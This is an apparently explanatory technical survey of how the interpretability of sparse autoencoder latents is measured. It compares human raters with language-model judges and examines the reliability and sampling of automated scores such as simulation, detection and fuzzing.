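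Labelling every image this way would have cost about $600 per explanation. The researchers cut this to $0.72 by sampling more heavily from images likely to affect the correlation, then correcting for the uneven sampling. They tested five methods of writing explanations on 200 neurons from two vision models. The best method averaged a correlation of only about 0.19. Rater errors account for part of this low figure, but it also suggests that many explanations fit a neuron's behaviour poorly beyond the images that activate it most. The researchers expect latents to be easier than neurons to explain from their strongest examples.

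### Does expertise help?

Training in machine learning seems to matter little for images, since experts did not clearly beat lay people on the two-image test (p = 0.44). Borowski and colleagues had expected experts to do better. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest advantage.

Crowdworkers make many errors even on easy questions. In a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard", Oikarinen and colleagues found that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer 13 percent of the time. When a concept is rare, this error rate can produce far more wrong marks than correct ones. If 10 of 1,000 images contain a lizard, a worker with that error rate will correctly mark about 9 of those 10 and wrongly mark about 129 others.

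Requiring several workers to agree reduces false positives. Under the same assumptions, an image that one worker marks has a 6 percent chance of containing a lizard. The chance rises to 31 percent if two out of two workers mark it, and to 75 percent if three out of three do. The calculation assumes that workers err independently, which is optimistic because a toy lizard or a salamander might fool all three. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that crowdworkers may favour simple descriptions over accurate ones that require specialist knowledge.

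Researchers know more about how models read text, but they also share habits. Marks and colleagues write that their choice of machine learning researchers as raters "certainly influenced" their results and that a random sample of people would probably vary more. High agreement within such a group may partly reflect shared training, and raters who agree can still miss the same things, such as the grammatical patterns these raters tended to overlook.

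Specialists are most useful when the examples are technical. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors that a medical search system uses to match questions with passages. Five clinicians read a machine-written description of each latent and a passage, then rated how likely the latent was to activate on the passage, from 1 for "definitely not" to 4 for "definitely yes". The test covered 30 latents, with 15 passages that activated the latent and 15 that did not.

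The researchers averaged the five clinicians' ratings and classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly. The three errors were all passages that activated the latent when the clinicians thought they would not. With so few passages, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 74 to 97 percent. Pooling the ratings also raises accuracy. If five people are each right 75 percent of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote will be right about 90 percent of the time. The pooled score therefore does not show how well one clinician would do or how much the five agreed.

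The 30 latents were also far from typical, because Bouchacourt and Brison drew them at random from the 60 with the highest automated interpretability scores. In the paper's main dictionary, the automated test covered 2,379 latents, so 60 would be the top 2.5 percent. The activating passages were clear cases too, since the latent had to be among the 20 strongest in each. The result is good evidence that clinicians can use the best descriptions to predict strong activations in medical text, but we can infer little from it about the rest of the dictionary.

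A clinician's knowledge should help with a passage about "urolithiasis", which a lay reader may not know means kidney stones. But the study had no lay raters, so it cannot show how much of the score depended on medical training.

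## Can a language model stand in for the human rater?

A language model can sort clear latents from confusing ones much as people do, at a far lower cost. Paulo and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 70B can explain a million latents for about $200 and test 100,000 of those explanations for less than $700. But developers also use a model's scores to decide which of two similar dictionaries is easier to understand, and there is much weaker evidence that the model would agree with people on that comparison.

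### Scoring one latent

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, give the example of a latent whose activation is 55.5 on "round" in a description of a bowl and 53 on "circular" in a text about craters on the Moon. To get an explanation of a latent, they show a language model 15 texts that activate it, strongest first, with the activating words marked, and ask for one sentence of at most 30 words. The explanation for this latent is that it fires on words for round or circular shapes, including "round", "circular", "rounded" and "cylindrical".

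The explanation depends on which texts the model is given. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent whose strongest examples are about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. An explanation based on those examples gave correct predictions 80 percent of the time. Examples from the whole activation range also included "buff" and "Buffy", and the resulting explanation was right 95 percent of the time. For a latent about food, however, the wider range led to a worse explanation, with an accuracy of 57 percent instead of 89.

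The oldest way to score an explanation is simulation, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced for neurons. A language model reads the explanation and predicts the activation on every token of a text. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p:

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)² )

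where ā and p̄ are the averages. In a 15-word passage about a tube, the round-shapes latent has an activation of 55 on "circular", 16.75 on "cylindrical" and zero on everything else. Counting each word as one token, three possible predictions would score as follows.

| Words that get a prediction of 10 (all others get 0) | Correlation |
|---|---|
| "circular" | 0.96 |
| "circular", "cylindrical" | 0.87 |
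| "circular", "cylindrical", "conical" | 0.68 |

The first prediction misses the activating word "cylindrical" but gets the highest score, because the latent fires only weakly on that word. Simulation therefore tests whether an explanation conveys how strongly a latent fires, and a short sentence seldom conveys that.

Simulation can also overrate broad explanations. The research group EleutherAI describes a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" covers every activation, and it loses points only if the test includes other uses of "stop". Tests rarely include those other uses, because researchers have usually run simulation on texts that activate the latent, sometimes with random texts added.

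Detection and fuzzing require only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the judge reads the explanation and decides which of several new texts activate the latent. For the round-shapes latent, one of these texts mentions "two big round holes" and another is about the eleventh round of a sports competition. A judge who follows the explanation would choose the first and reject the second. If the latent fires on both, the rejection is wrong and lowers the explanation's score.

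In fuzzing, the judge reads texts with highlighted tokens and decides whether every highlighted token fits the explanation. A highlight on "round" in "two big round holes" fits, but one on "big" does not. The judge does not have to find the activating word, which makes fuzzing easier than simulation. One latent in Gemma 2 9B fires on parts of certain web addresses and scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to work out which part of each address mattered. Another latent, with the explanation "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. Nearly every English text contains such a verb, so the explanation helps a judge recognise the right word but not the right text.

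Methods for scoring explanations often disagree. Across 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation scores, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation scores.

Rubric grading, in which the model reads a latent's activating examples and gives it a mark, is closest to an ordinary human rating. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o describes each latent, classifies what triggers it and assigns a score, which the researchers average over 100 latents per method. Unlike the other tests, a rubric has no right answer to check the judge against. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which rated the coherence of 75 latents without being told which dictionary each came from. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74, which shows they were not arbitrary, but two language models may share tendencies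 that people lack.

A language model can also take the intruder test described in *How do intruder and forced-choice tests measure a latent?*, using the same five texts a person would see. This version doesn't require an explanation of the latent.

In tests that use an explanation, researchers can check whether the judge relies on it. Chen ran simulation on texts without the highlighting clue described earlier. A scorer called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.33 across 49 latents when given their real explanations and 0.01 when given shuffled ones, so it depended almost entirely on the explanation. Jev scored higher on the original texts, which included the clue, for 44 of the 49 latents, but those texts also differed in length and composition.

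### Early comparisons with people

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2, and hired contractors to write and evaluate explanations for comparison. In its summary of the work, OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring explanation might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes only a correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons fired on all the texts that matched GPT-4's explanations and on no others, and found high error rates even for the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident.

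Paulo and colleagues made the first detailed comparison of human ratings and automated scores for latents. People rated how well 81 explanations fitted a total of 700 texts, from 1 (the explanation was unrelated) to 4 (it described the activating tokens). The researchers averaged these ratings for each latent before comparing them with the automated scores.

| Automated score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
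|---|---|
| fuzzing | 0.69 |
| simulation | 0.60 |
| detection | 0.59 |
| surprisal | 0.34 |
| embedding | 0.32 |

The last two methods require less compute or are more experimental. Surprisal measures how much the explanation helps a model predict the text itself, and embedding measures the similarity between vectors for the explanation and the text.

With 81 explanations, the 95 percent interval for fuzzing's correlation runs from about 0.56 to 0.79, so its lead over simulation and detection may be due to chance. Also, people judged the explanations, while the models used them to make predictions. A correlation well below 1 could reflect that difference as much as any weakness in the models.

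### Agreement on the intruder test

Paulo and Belrose removed this problem by giving people and models the same task. For each of 56 latents, they compared the share of intruders that a human found with the share that five language models found.

| Judge | Correlation with the human score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
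| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |

Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, found only 27 percent of the intruders, not much more than the 20 percent expected from guessing, so its accuracy cannot measure how hard the task is for people.

The 95 percent interval for Claude's correlation follows from a standard transformation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.84 and n = 56, Fisher's z is 1.22, with a standard error of 0.14. Converting the ends of the 95% interval back to correlations gives a range of 0.74 to 0.90. Even a correlation of 0.74 would be enough to separate the clearest latents from the most confusing ones.

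A correlation of 0.84 between Claude's scores and the human scores is too low to predict the human score for one latent precisely. The published results suggest that the human scores had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so the human score for a given latent would still vary around the value predicted from Claude's score with a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the predicted score were 65 percent, the human score could easily be 45 or 85.

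Some of this spread comes from noise in the human score, since the human saw only 10 to 20 prompts for each latent. By a rough calculation, this noise would limit the correlation to about 0.9 even if Claude and the human found exactly the same latents difficult. The observed correlation was therefore close to the highest the experiment could have shown.

Two people who rated a smaller set of 40 latents had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlations with them were 0.86 and 0.69. This is only weak evidence that Claude is about as good as a second person, because each person saw just three to five prompts per latent. If they had seen different prompts, the noise from so few prompts should have limited their correlation to a little above 0.5, so they probably answered the same ones. Part of the 0.87 would then come from some prompts being easy or hard for everyone. The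 interval for the 0.69 is also wide, from about 0.48 to 0.82.

A correlation does not show whether two judges give equally high scores. It would be 1 even if Claude had scored every latent exactly 20 points below the human. Claude did tend to score latents lower than the human did. Its scores can therefore help to rank latents, but they probably understate how many latents people would understand.

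### Newer judges

Jin and colleagues ran a user study with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Three annotators with high-school-level English each studied 30 latents. For each latent, they wrote their own explanation, then predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it. Their predictions matched the model's 97.8, 96.7 and 97.6 percent of the time, averaging 97.3 percent. Their scores for the 30 latents correlated with the model's at 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86, averaging 0.74.

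The correlation was only 0.74 despite 97.3 percent agreement because the latents all had similar scores. An annotator disagreed with the model on only about 12 of 450 texts, and each disagreement changed the difference between their scores for a latent by one-fifteenth, or 6.7 points. If the disagreements were scattered at random, a correlation of 0.74 implies that the latents' scores had a standard deviation of only about 6 points, which is less than the effect of a single answer.

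The match rate also depends on how easy the texts are to judge. In the published example, most of the texts that don't mention round shapes are about unrelated topics, such as Facebook or a Packers assistant coach. Anyone who knew the latent had something to do with shapes would reject them. The study is good evidence that GPT-5-mini can replace people on this test, but weaker evidence that it would agree with people about closely related texts.

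Liu and colleagues tested a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the harder task of judging whether a proposed link between a latent's input and output made sense. Its scores for 40 latents had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the ratings of two researchers, whose ratings correlated at 0.87 with each other. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote the interpretations, and it could revise them for up to ten rounds based on its own scores. Across 250 latents, revision raised the share that passed all the tests from 8 to 80 percent. Revising this way could raise the model's scores without improving the interpretations as much for people.

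To check for this, Liu and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, score the final interpretations without seeing the original scores. The two models agreed on whether the link between input and output passed 80.4 percent of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.65. DeepSeek agreed more closely with the researchers, but that check used 40 latents deliberately chosen to vary, which made a high correlation easier to achieve.

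*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) compared human and model raters on a related problem. Some language models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and the researchers wrote explanations of which tokens each expert receives. Two people and a language model then judged 150 texts against explanations for 25 experts. The two people agreed with each other on 81 percent of the texts (kappa 0.49), while people and the model agreed on 86 percent (kappa 0.60). The difference was not statistically significant. An expert usually handles many unrelated concepts, so these explanations may be harder to apply than those for latents.

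The least favourable comparison comes from *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), which concerns latents for high-level concepts. Qwen3-235B-Thinking and a panel of three psychologists judged whether each of 723 candidates was valid.

| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepted | 103 | 183 |
| Model rejected | 35 | 402 |

The model accepted 75 percent of the latents that the psychologists accepted, but the psychologists rejected nearly two-thirds of the model's choices. The two agreed on 70 percent of candidates, with a kappa of only 0.31. The researchers concluded that human oversight was still essential and had a psychologist review the model's labels.

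In this study the model was much more lenient than people, whereas Claude scored latents lower than the human did on the intruder test. This may be because an intruder item has a right answer, while a judgment of validity depends on where the judge sets the threshold. A model may be good at finding patterns and still accept ones that experts would consider too weak.

### Can a model compare two dictionaries?

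A model that agrees closely with human raters about latents within one dictionary may still fail to detect a small difference between two dictionaries.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| average human score | 70% | 72% |
| average model score | 60% | 58% |
| correlation within the dictionary | 1 | 1 |

The model scores every latent in A 10 points too low and every latent in B 14 points too low. Within each dictionary, its scores correlate perfectly with the human scores, because a correlation ignores any constant difference, but they put the two dictionaries in the wrong order.

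A model might underrate B's latents because they depend more on context, which people notice but the model misses. Similarly, in the Anthropic experiment with shuffled weights, the human preferred the real latents, but the automated test gave the shuffled model a higher median. Topic model research also had this problem when a formula that ranked older models accurately exaggerated the advantages of a newer kind.

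Testing a model for this kind of bias would take more human ratings than researchers have usually collected. Suppose human and model scores both have a standard deviation of 25 points and correlate at 0.84. People would then have to rate about 380 latents from each of two dictionaries to measure the difference in the model's bias between them to within 2 points. Paulo and Belrose had human ratings for about 14 latents from each of their four dictionaries.

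Chance could also explain small differences between dictionaries' scores. Jin and colleagues report an average automated score of 0.924 for their new dictionary and 0.921 for the standard one it was based on, using a sample of 128 latents from each. With the standard deviation of 6 points estimated above, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.7 points, more than twice the actual gap of 0.3. GPT-5 ranked all five dictionaries in the study in the same order as GPT-5-mini, but it scored the same latents, so any luck in the choice of latents would affect both rankings. Jin and colleagues conclude only that their method does not significantly affect interpretability.

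Language models make it affordable to score more latents, which reduces chance errors but does not correct a bias that favours one dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues note that automated scores often distinguish poorly between dictionary designs and may not capture what a researcher learns by studying latents closely.

### Tests chosen with the training loss

In August 2024, Anthropic published two tests for comparing dictionaries. In the contrastive test, described earlier, Claude has to predict which of two nearly identical sentences activates a latent. The concepts that distinguish the sentences range from photosynthesis and sarcasm to a beached whale. The researchers calculated both plain accuracy and a version that gives more weight to strong activations:

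weighted accuracy = Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and wᵢ is the latent's activation on the sentence divided by its highest activation in the training data. If Claude is right about a latent at 90 percent of its maximum and wrong about another at 10 percent, plain accuracy is 50 percent and weighted accuracy is 90 percent.

In the sort test, Claude sees strong examples for two latents, then decides which of the two a new example is more likely to activate. This is easy if one latent represents round shapes and the other represents legal terms, but harder if the other represents spherical objects. The test can therefore show whether similar latents have distinguishable meanings, but the version the researchers chose for comparing dictionaries uses random pairs, which will usually be easy to tell apart.

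To choose among many possible metrics, the team trained dictionaries that varied in number of latents and length of training, then kept three metrics that improved reliably as the loss fell. These were the sort test on random pairs and the two versions of the contrastive test. They explained that earlier experiments had given them a "strong prior" that a lower loss means better latents.

This is reasonable for large differences. A dictionary that has barely begun training will have a high loss and poor latents, and a useful test should detect that. But the method relies on loss and interpretability improving together, which an interpretability test should help to check. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption, which leaves unexplained gaps in when a latent fires, got worse in larger dictionaries of every design they tested, though only slightly for one. Reconstruction generally improved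 with size. Scores on a test that correctly penalised those gaps could therefore get worse as the loss improved, and Anthropic's method would reject that test.

Anthropic then used the tests to compare six dictionary designs, with Claude 3 Haiku as the judge. The newer designs beat the standard one, but the researchers warned that their tests probably could not distinguish the newer designs from one another. They saw the overall result as support for their method. Human ratings of the same dictionaries would have been a more independent check, because people could have ranked the dictionaries differently from the ranking by loss.

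### Should people remain the standard?

Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the "gold standard" and consider a model's judgments valid only if they correlate strongly with people's. The best argument for this view is that interpretability is about what people can understand. If a model labels a latent correctly but nobody can see how the label fits the examples, an auditor who uses the label can't check it and has to trust one AI system's account of another. If developers stopped collecting human ratings, they would also have no way to notice when models and people began to disagree.

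The best argument against judging a model by its agreement with human ratings is that the ratings contain errors, which a better judge would not repeat. Raters can miss a grammatical pattern such as plural nouns, as they did in the study of sparse feature circuits, and a model that correctly identifies the pattern will disagree with them. People also report patterns in random sentences. As models improve, their correlation with human ratings could therefore fall even as their explanations get better, and anyone who treated the ratings as the standard would choose the worse model.

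Paulo and Belrose saw little sign that models were finding patterns that people miss. The human mostly scored higher than Claude, which they considered good news. But that was only a general tendency across 56 latents, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 is now an old model. A current model might recognise, for example, that a latent fires on base64 strings that encode English sentences, where a human rater would see only random letters and digits.

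Much of the disagreement disappears if researchers separate an explanation's accuracy from its usefulness to people. They can check accuracy against the latent's activations on new texts, so they don't have to treat human or model opinion as the standard. Only people can show whether they understand the explanation, but they don't have to discover the pattern themselves. Researchers can give them the model's explanation and ask them to predict new activations, as in the study with five clinicians. Most people could probably recognise plural nouns once told to look for them. The base64 latent would fail this test unless the raters had a decoder, and researchers should provide one only if the dictionary's users would have one too.

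## Do the scores and rankings hold when the measurement is repeated?

A score is informative about a latent only if repeating the measurement gives roughly the same result. Statisticians call this property reliability. It is separate from validity, which is whether the score measures what it is meant to measure, in this case how well people can understand the latent.

An automated score can be reliable without measuring how well latents work for steering. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin shuffled the directions in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, so that each latent fired on the same text as before but had another latent's direction. The average automated score stayed at 0.790. But the score fell from 0.70 to 0.29 on a test of whether steering with the latents can change one fact in the model's answers without disturbing others.

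An unreliable score cannot be valid, because noise limits how closely it can follow anything else. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how people judge the authenticity of images, takes a rule from classical test theory: the correlation between a score and the true value behind it equals the square root of the score's reliability. If two noisy measures have the same true value behind them, the highest correlation one can expect between them is

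r_max = √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose an automated score has a reliability of 0.18 and a human rating has one of 0.80. Their correlation would then be at most about 0.38, even if both measured exactly the same kind of clarity in a latent. A researcher who saw it might wrongly conclude that the automated score measures something else.

### Two measures of repeatability

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

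ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The within-latent variance reflects how much one latent's score changes from one measurement to the next. If the latents' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement noise has the same standard deviation, the ICC is 0.5. An ICC of 1 means each latent gets the same score every time, and 0 means the scores show no stable differences between latents. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. By a common convention, values under 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good.

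Top-k overlap is more relevant to someone who wants a list of the clearest latents. It compares the k best latents from one measurement with the k best from another:

J = latents on both lists / latents on either list

Two random lists of k latents drawn from N would have a J of about k/(2N − k). Dividing the observed J by this figure gives the lift over chance. With 239 latents and lists of ten, the lift is about 2.5 if the two lists share one latent and about 47 if they are identical.

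### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues used both measures in July 2026 to find out what automated scores depend on. They studied dictionaries for two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 latents in each experiment. Google's Gemini Flash wrote most of the explanations and judged all of them.

Three of the four scores were simulation, detection and fuzzing, described in the previous section. The fourth, purity, comes from *FADE*. A language model rates how clearly each text matches the explanation, and purity is high if the latent fires more strongly on matching texts than on the others.

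Each experiment changed one part of the procedure:

- the corpus, which was the Pile, a collection of web pages called C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
- the draw, meaning ten texts picked at random from the 100 that activated the latent most, repeated five times
- the explaining model, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation

The table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B.

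| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| explaining model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Drawing new texts changed the rankings far more than paraphrasing did. On Pythia, the top-ten detection lists from two paraphrases shared about nine latents, while the lists from two draws of texts shared about one, compared with 0.4 expected by chance. On Apertus, the detection lists from two draws overlapped exactly as much as expected by chance. Simulation lists from two draws overlapped slightly less than expected by chance on both models. Fuzzing lists overlapped the most across draws, with about two or three latents in common.

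The experiments in the bottom two rows kept the test texts fixed, so their high figures show only that the judge is consistent when it scores the same texts again. An easy set of texts could raise a latent's score every time and be counted as a stable property of the latent. *C²R* reports correlations above 0.81 between the scores given by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. That result covers a change of judge, which van der Ben and colleagues did not test, but not a change of texts.

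### Stable averages, unstable latents

The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, but the scores of individual latents did not repeat well. The ICC of 0.18 means that most of the differences between latents in any one draw were noise. The average stayed stable because chance increases in some latents' scores offset chance decreases in others.

Chanin's results show how well averages can repeat. For one Gemma dictionary, he measured the automated score five times, each time with a new random sample of 1,000 latents. The average was 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. To compare two dictionaries measured once each, he calculates the smallest difference that one should trust as

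3.93 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016

The factor of 3.93 allows for noise in both scores and for having estimated that noise from only five runs.

The ranking of dictionaries can change between training runs even when each dictionary's average score is repeatable, because training also involves chance. Chanin trained four variants of one dictionary design, three times each. The same variant did not get the best automated score in all three runs, and differences between the variants accounted for only 16 percent of the score's variance. The rest came from random differences between training runs and from fluctuations during training. So a researcher who trains each variant once can measure the scores very precisely and still pick the wrong variant.

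### How many draws would be enough?

Averaging several draws makes the score for a single latent more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k measurements, each with a reliability of ρ:

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Solving for k gives

k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R))

Pythia's detection score has an ICC (ρ) of 0.18, so a researcher would have to average 19 draws to reach a reliability of 0.8 (0.8 × 0.82 / (0.18 × 0.2) = 18.2, rounded up). The five draws in the study would reach only 0.52. Apertus, with an ICC of 0.07, would need more than 50 draws to reach 0.8. The formula gives no number of draws for simulation, because averaging cannot reveal differences that the scores do not contain.

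The formula assumes that the errors in different draws are independent. Nineteen draws of ten texts make 190, but the pool held only 100 for each latent, so many texts would be drawn more than once. A larger pool would help, but it would also include weaker activations, which would change what the score measures.

Researchers can instead use more examples in a single test. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* used a median of 42 intruder trials per latent, spread over the range of the latent's activations. A score based on these trials is much more reliable than one based on a single set of ten strong examples.

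### How much of the noise comes from the experiment?

In the near-zero results for simulation, the average over 239 latents moved far more from one draw to the next than the roughly 0.02 expected if the draws were random for each latent separately. It moved in the same way on both models.

| Draw | Average simulation score, Pythia | Average simulation score, Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
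| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

Something must have shifted all the latents' scores together. Each draw may have used the same random seed for every latent, and so taken texts from the same positions in every latent's list. The version of the ICC that van der Ben and colleagues used for draws counts such a shared shift as noise, although it does not change the latents' ranking.

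Removing the shift, using the paper's published averages and standard deviations, raises the ICC for simulation from −0.02 to about 0.12 on Pythia and from −0.05 to about 0.04 on Apertus. Both values are still very poor, but the paper's statement that repeated draws rank latents less consistently than chance seems to come from the shift.

The shift also explains much of the spread in the paper's most striking example, a Pythia latent for algebraic equations. Its five explanations were nearly identical, yet its simulation scores ran from −0.18 to 0.73. Subtracting each draw's average leaves all but one of the five scores within 0.09 of zero.

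Small samples probably account for much of the remaining noise. With the simulation prompt that van der Ben and colleagues published, the simulator gives one number per text instead of the usual one per token. If the score is a correlation over ten texts, a latent with no true correlation would have scores with a standard deviation of about 0.33 by chance alone. The observed standard deviations within a draw were between 0.21 and 0.35. The result is a good reason to distrust this version of simulation, but a weaker reason to distrust versions that use hundreds of tokens.

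Detection has a similar problem. The judge sorts ten activating and ten non-activating texts, so changing its answer on one text moves the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation of the scores across all latents. Many latents must therefore have tied, so a list of the ten best depends partly on how the software orders ties. The near-chance overlap would be more worrying if the score had finer steps.

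### A narrow range of quality

The ICC also depends on which latents are in the sample. On Pythia, the detection figures imply noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 and true differences with one of only about 0.023. If the same test, with the same noise, covered latents whose true scores had a standard deviation of 0.10, the ICC would be

0.10² / (0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.8

A low ICC can therefore mean that the test is noisy or that the latents are very similar. In this study, average detection scores across draws were only about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5, so the test did little to separate good latents from the rest. Average fuzzing scores were even closer to chance, at about 0.53. Paulo and colleagues found much higher fuzzing scores for their dictionaries, so the advice not to rely on fuzzing alone may apply mainly to this implementation.

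For Apertus, the detection ICC was 0.41 across corpora and 0.07 across draws, even though a new corpus also means new texts and so should lower the ICC at least as much as a new draw. The ICC was probably higher across corpora because the scores in that experiment were almost three times as spread out.

The protein study had the same problem. Its researchers first compared their most and least stable latents within a band of frequently active ones and found no difference in interpretability. They later realised that almost no latent in that band was clearly interpretable, so the comparison could show little difference.

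### Should a latent score the same on every corpus?

Some latents should score differently when the corpus changes. A latent for comments in assembly language may have dozens of clear examples on GitHub and only accidental ones on Wikipedia. A low score on Wikipedia is then correct, because the explanation fails there.

Van der Ben and colleagues accept this point, but argue that it cannot explain the poor agreement between the Pile and C4, both of which they describe as general web text. The Pile also contains code and academic papers, which weakens their argument. And because each corpus supplied new texts, the comparison cannot separate any effect of the corpus from ordinary sampling noise. Two separate samples from each corpus would have shown how much the corpus itself matters.

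### Pipeline against architecture

Van der Ben and colleagues compared three dictionary designs, and their main conclusion is that the pipeline matters more than the design. They divided the variation in scores among five sources. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50 percent of the variation, the corpus for 38 percent and the design for 2 percent. The design accounted for at most 3 percent in seven of the eight combinations of model and score, and for 15 percent in the other, detection on Apertus.

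These percentages seem to measure different kinds of variation. The latents in different dictionaries do not correspond, so the researchers could compare designs only by their average scores. The published figures are consistent with a calculation in which the pipeline's share measures changes in the scores of single latents, while the design's share measures differences between three averages. Noise of 0.05 in each latent's score shrinks to about 0.003 in an average of 250 latents. A pipeline could therefore have the largest share in this table and still rank the three dictionaries correctly.

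On Apertus, one design averaged 0.70 on detection and the other two averaged about 0.62. This gap is roughly eight times its sampling error and about 0.7 standard deviations, although the paper describes all the differences on this model as small.

The same dictionary scored 0.70 in one experiment but averaged only 0.62 in the experiment on explaining models, although both used the same corpus and Gemini Flash wrote the explanations in both. A reader who found these scores in separate papers could easily mistake the gap for an improvement in dictionary design. One cause may be the choice of latents. On the Pile, 244 Apertus latents had at least one activating text, but only 130 had ten, and experiments that treated the latents with fewer than ten differently would get different averages.

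Two of the paper's claims therefore hold: a single draw of ten texts is a poor way to pick out the best latents, and scores from papers with different pipelines are not comparable. The study does not show that differences between designs disappear when one team tests them all in the same way. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that every paper state its corpus, sampling method, number of draws and explaining model, and report at least one measure of stability.

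### Has anyone repeated a human rating?

No study of dictionary latents appears to have asked people to rate the same latents again with new examples. In the Gated SAE study, one person rated each latent once. In the JumpReLU study, each of five raters scored a latent from every dictionary, and the paper mentions no repeat ratings. Liu and colleagues had two researchers judge 40 latents from the same examples. Their high kappa shows that two people can agree about one set of examples, but not that they would reach the same verdict if they saw new examples for the same latent.

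Bolukbasi and colleagues found an apparent song neuron in BERT, which is a reason to doubt that a latent's interpretability score would always hold when the measurement is repeated. Nobody has measured how often sparse latents create the same illusion.

Paulo and Belrose's intruder test allows a rough estimate of how reliable human scores are, because each latent's score averages many separate items. If the items were independent, the spread of the scores would imply a reliability of about 0.8 for a latent's whole score and about 0.2 for a single item. By this estimate, one person's answer to an item is about as unreliable as one draw of the detection score on Pythia.

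Ratings in other fields show how much a single score can depend on the rater. *SCRIBE* (2026), which concerns the meanings of words, collected human ratings of 323 items. It estimates that about 14 raters per item are needed for an average rating with a reliability of 0.90, and 25 to 29 when people judge the items in context. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine people rated an interpretability system on six qualities, including comprehensibility and faithfulness. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for one rater was only 0.04 to 0.11, although more than three-quarters of the ratings agreed to within one point on every quality. The paper attributes the low ICC to experts and novices using the scale differently, but it could also be low partly because true quality varied little.

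Existing data could show whether a different group of people would rank the units in the same order. In Zimmermann and colleagues' large experiment on vision models, 30 people saw each unit, and nobody saw the same unit twice within a task. Researchers could split the 30 at random into two groups of 15 and correlate the two sets of scores. If each group had also seen different pictures, the correlation would test whether the ranking holds with new examples as well as new people.

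## Which latents and examples can speak for a whole dictionary?

Nobody can rate a million latents, so researchers estimate what share of a dictionary is interpretable by rating a sample. Even perfectly repeatable scores would mislead if the sample left out an important group of latents, or if readers confused a share of latents with a share of activations.

### Which latents count?

Before their blind ratings, Bricken and colleagues dropped the 168 dead latents and the 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million, which left 3,636 of 4,096. If raters found 76 percent of the remaining latents interpretable and would have found none of the dropped ones interpretable, the share for the whole dictionary would be about 67 percent.

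| Latents counted | Number | Share interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| all except dead and ultra-rare | 3,636 | 76% |
| all except dead | 3,928 | 70% |
| all | 4,096 | 67% |

The choice of latents matters more for other dictionaries. Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model and found no dead latents, but more than half of the dictionary belonged to a cluster of latents that activate extremely rarely. If 76 percent of the other latents were interpretable and none in that cluster were, less than 38 percent of the whole dictionary would be interpretable.

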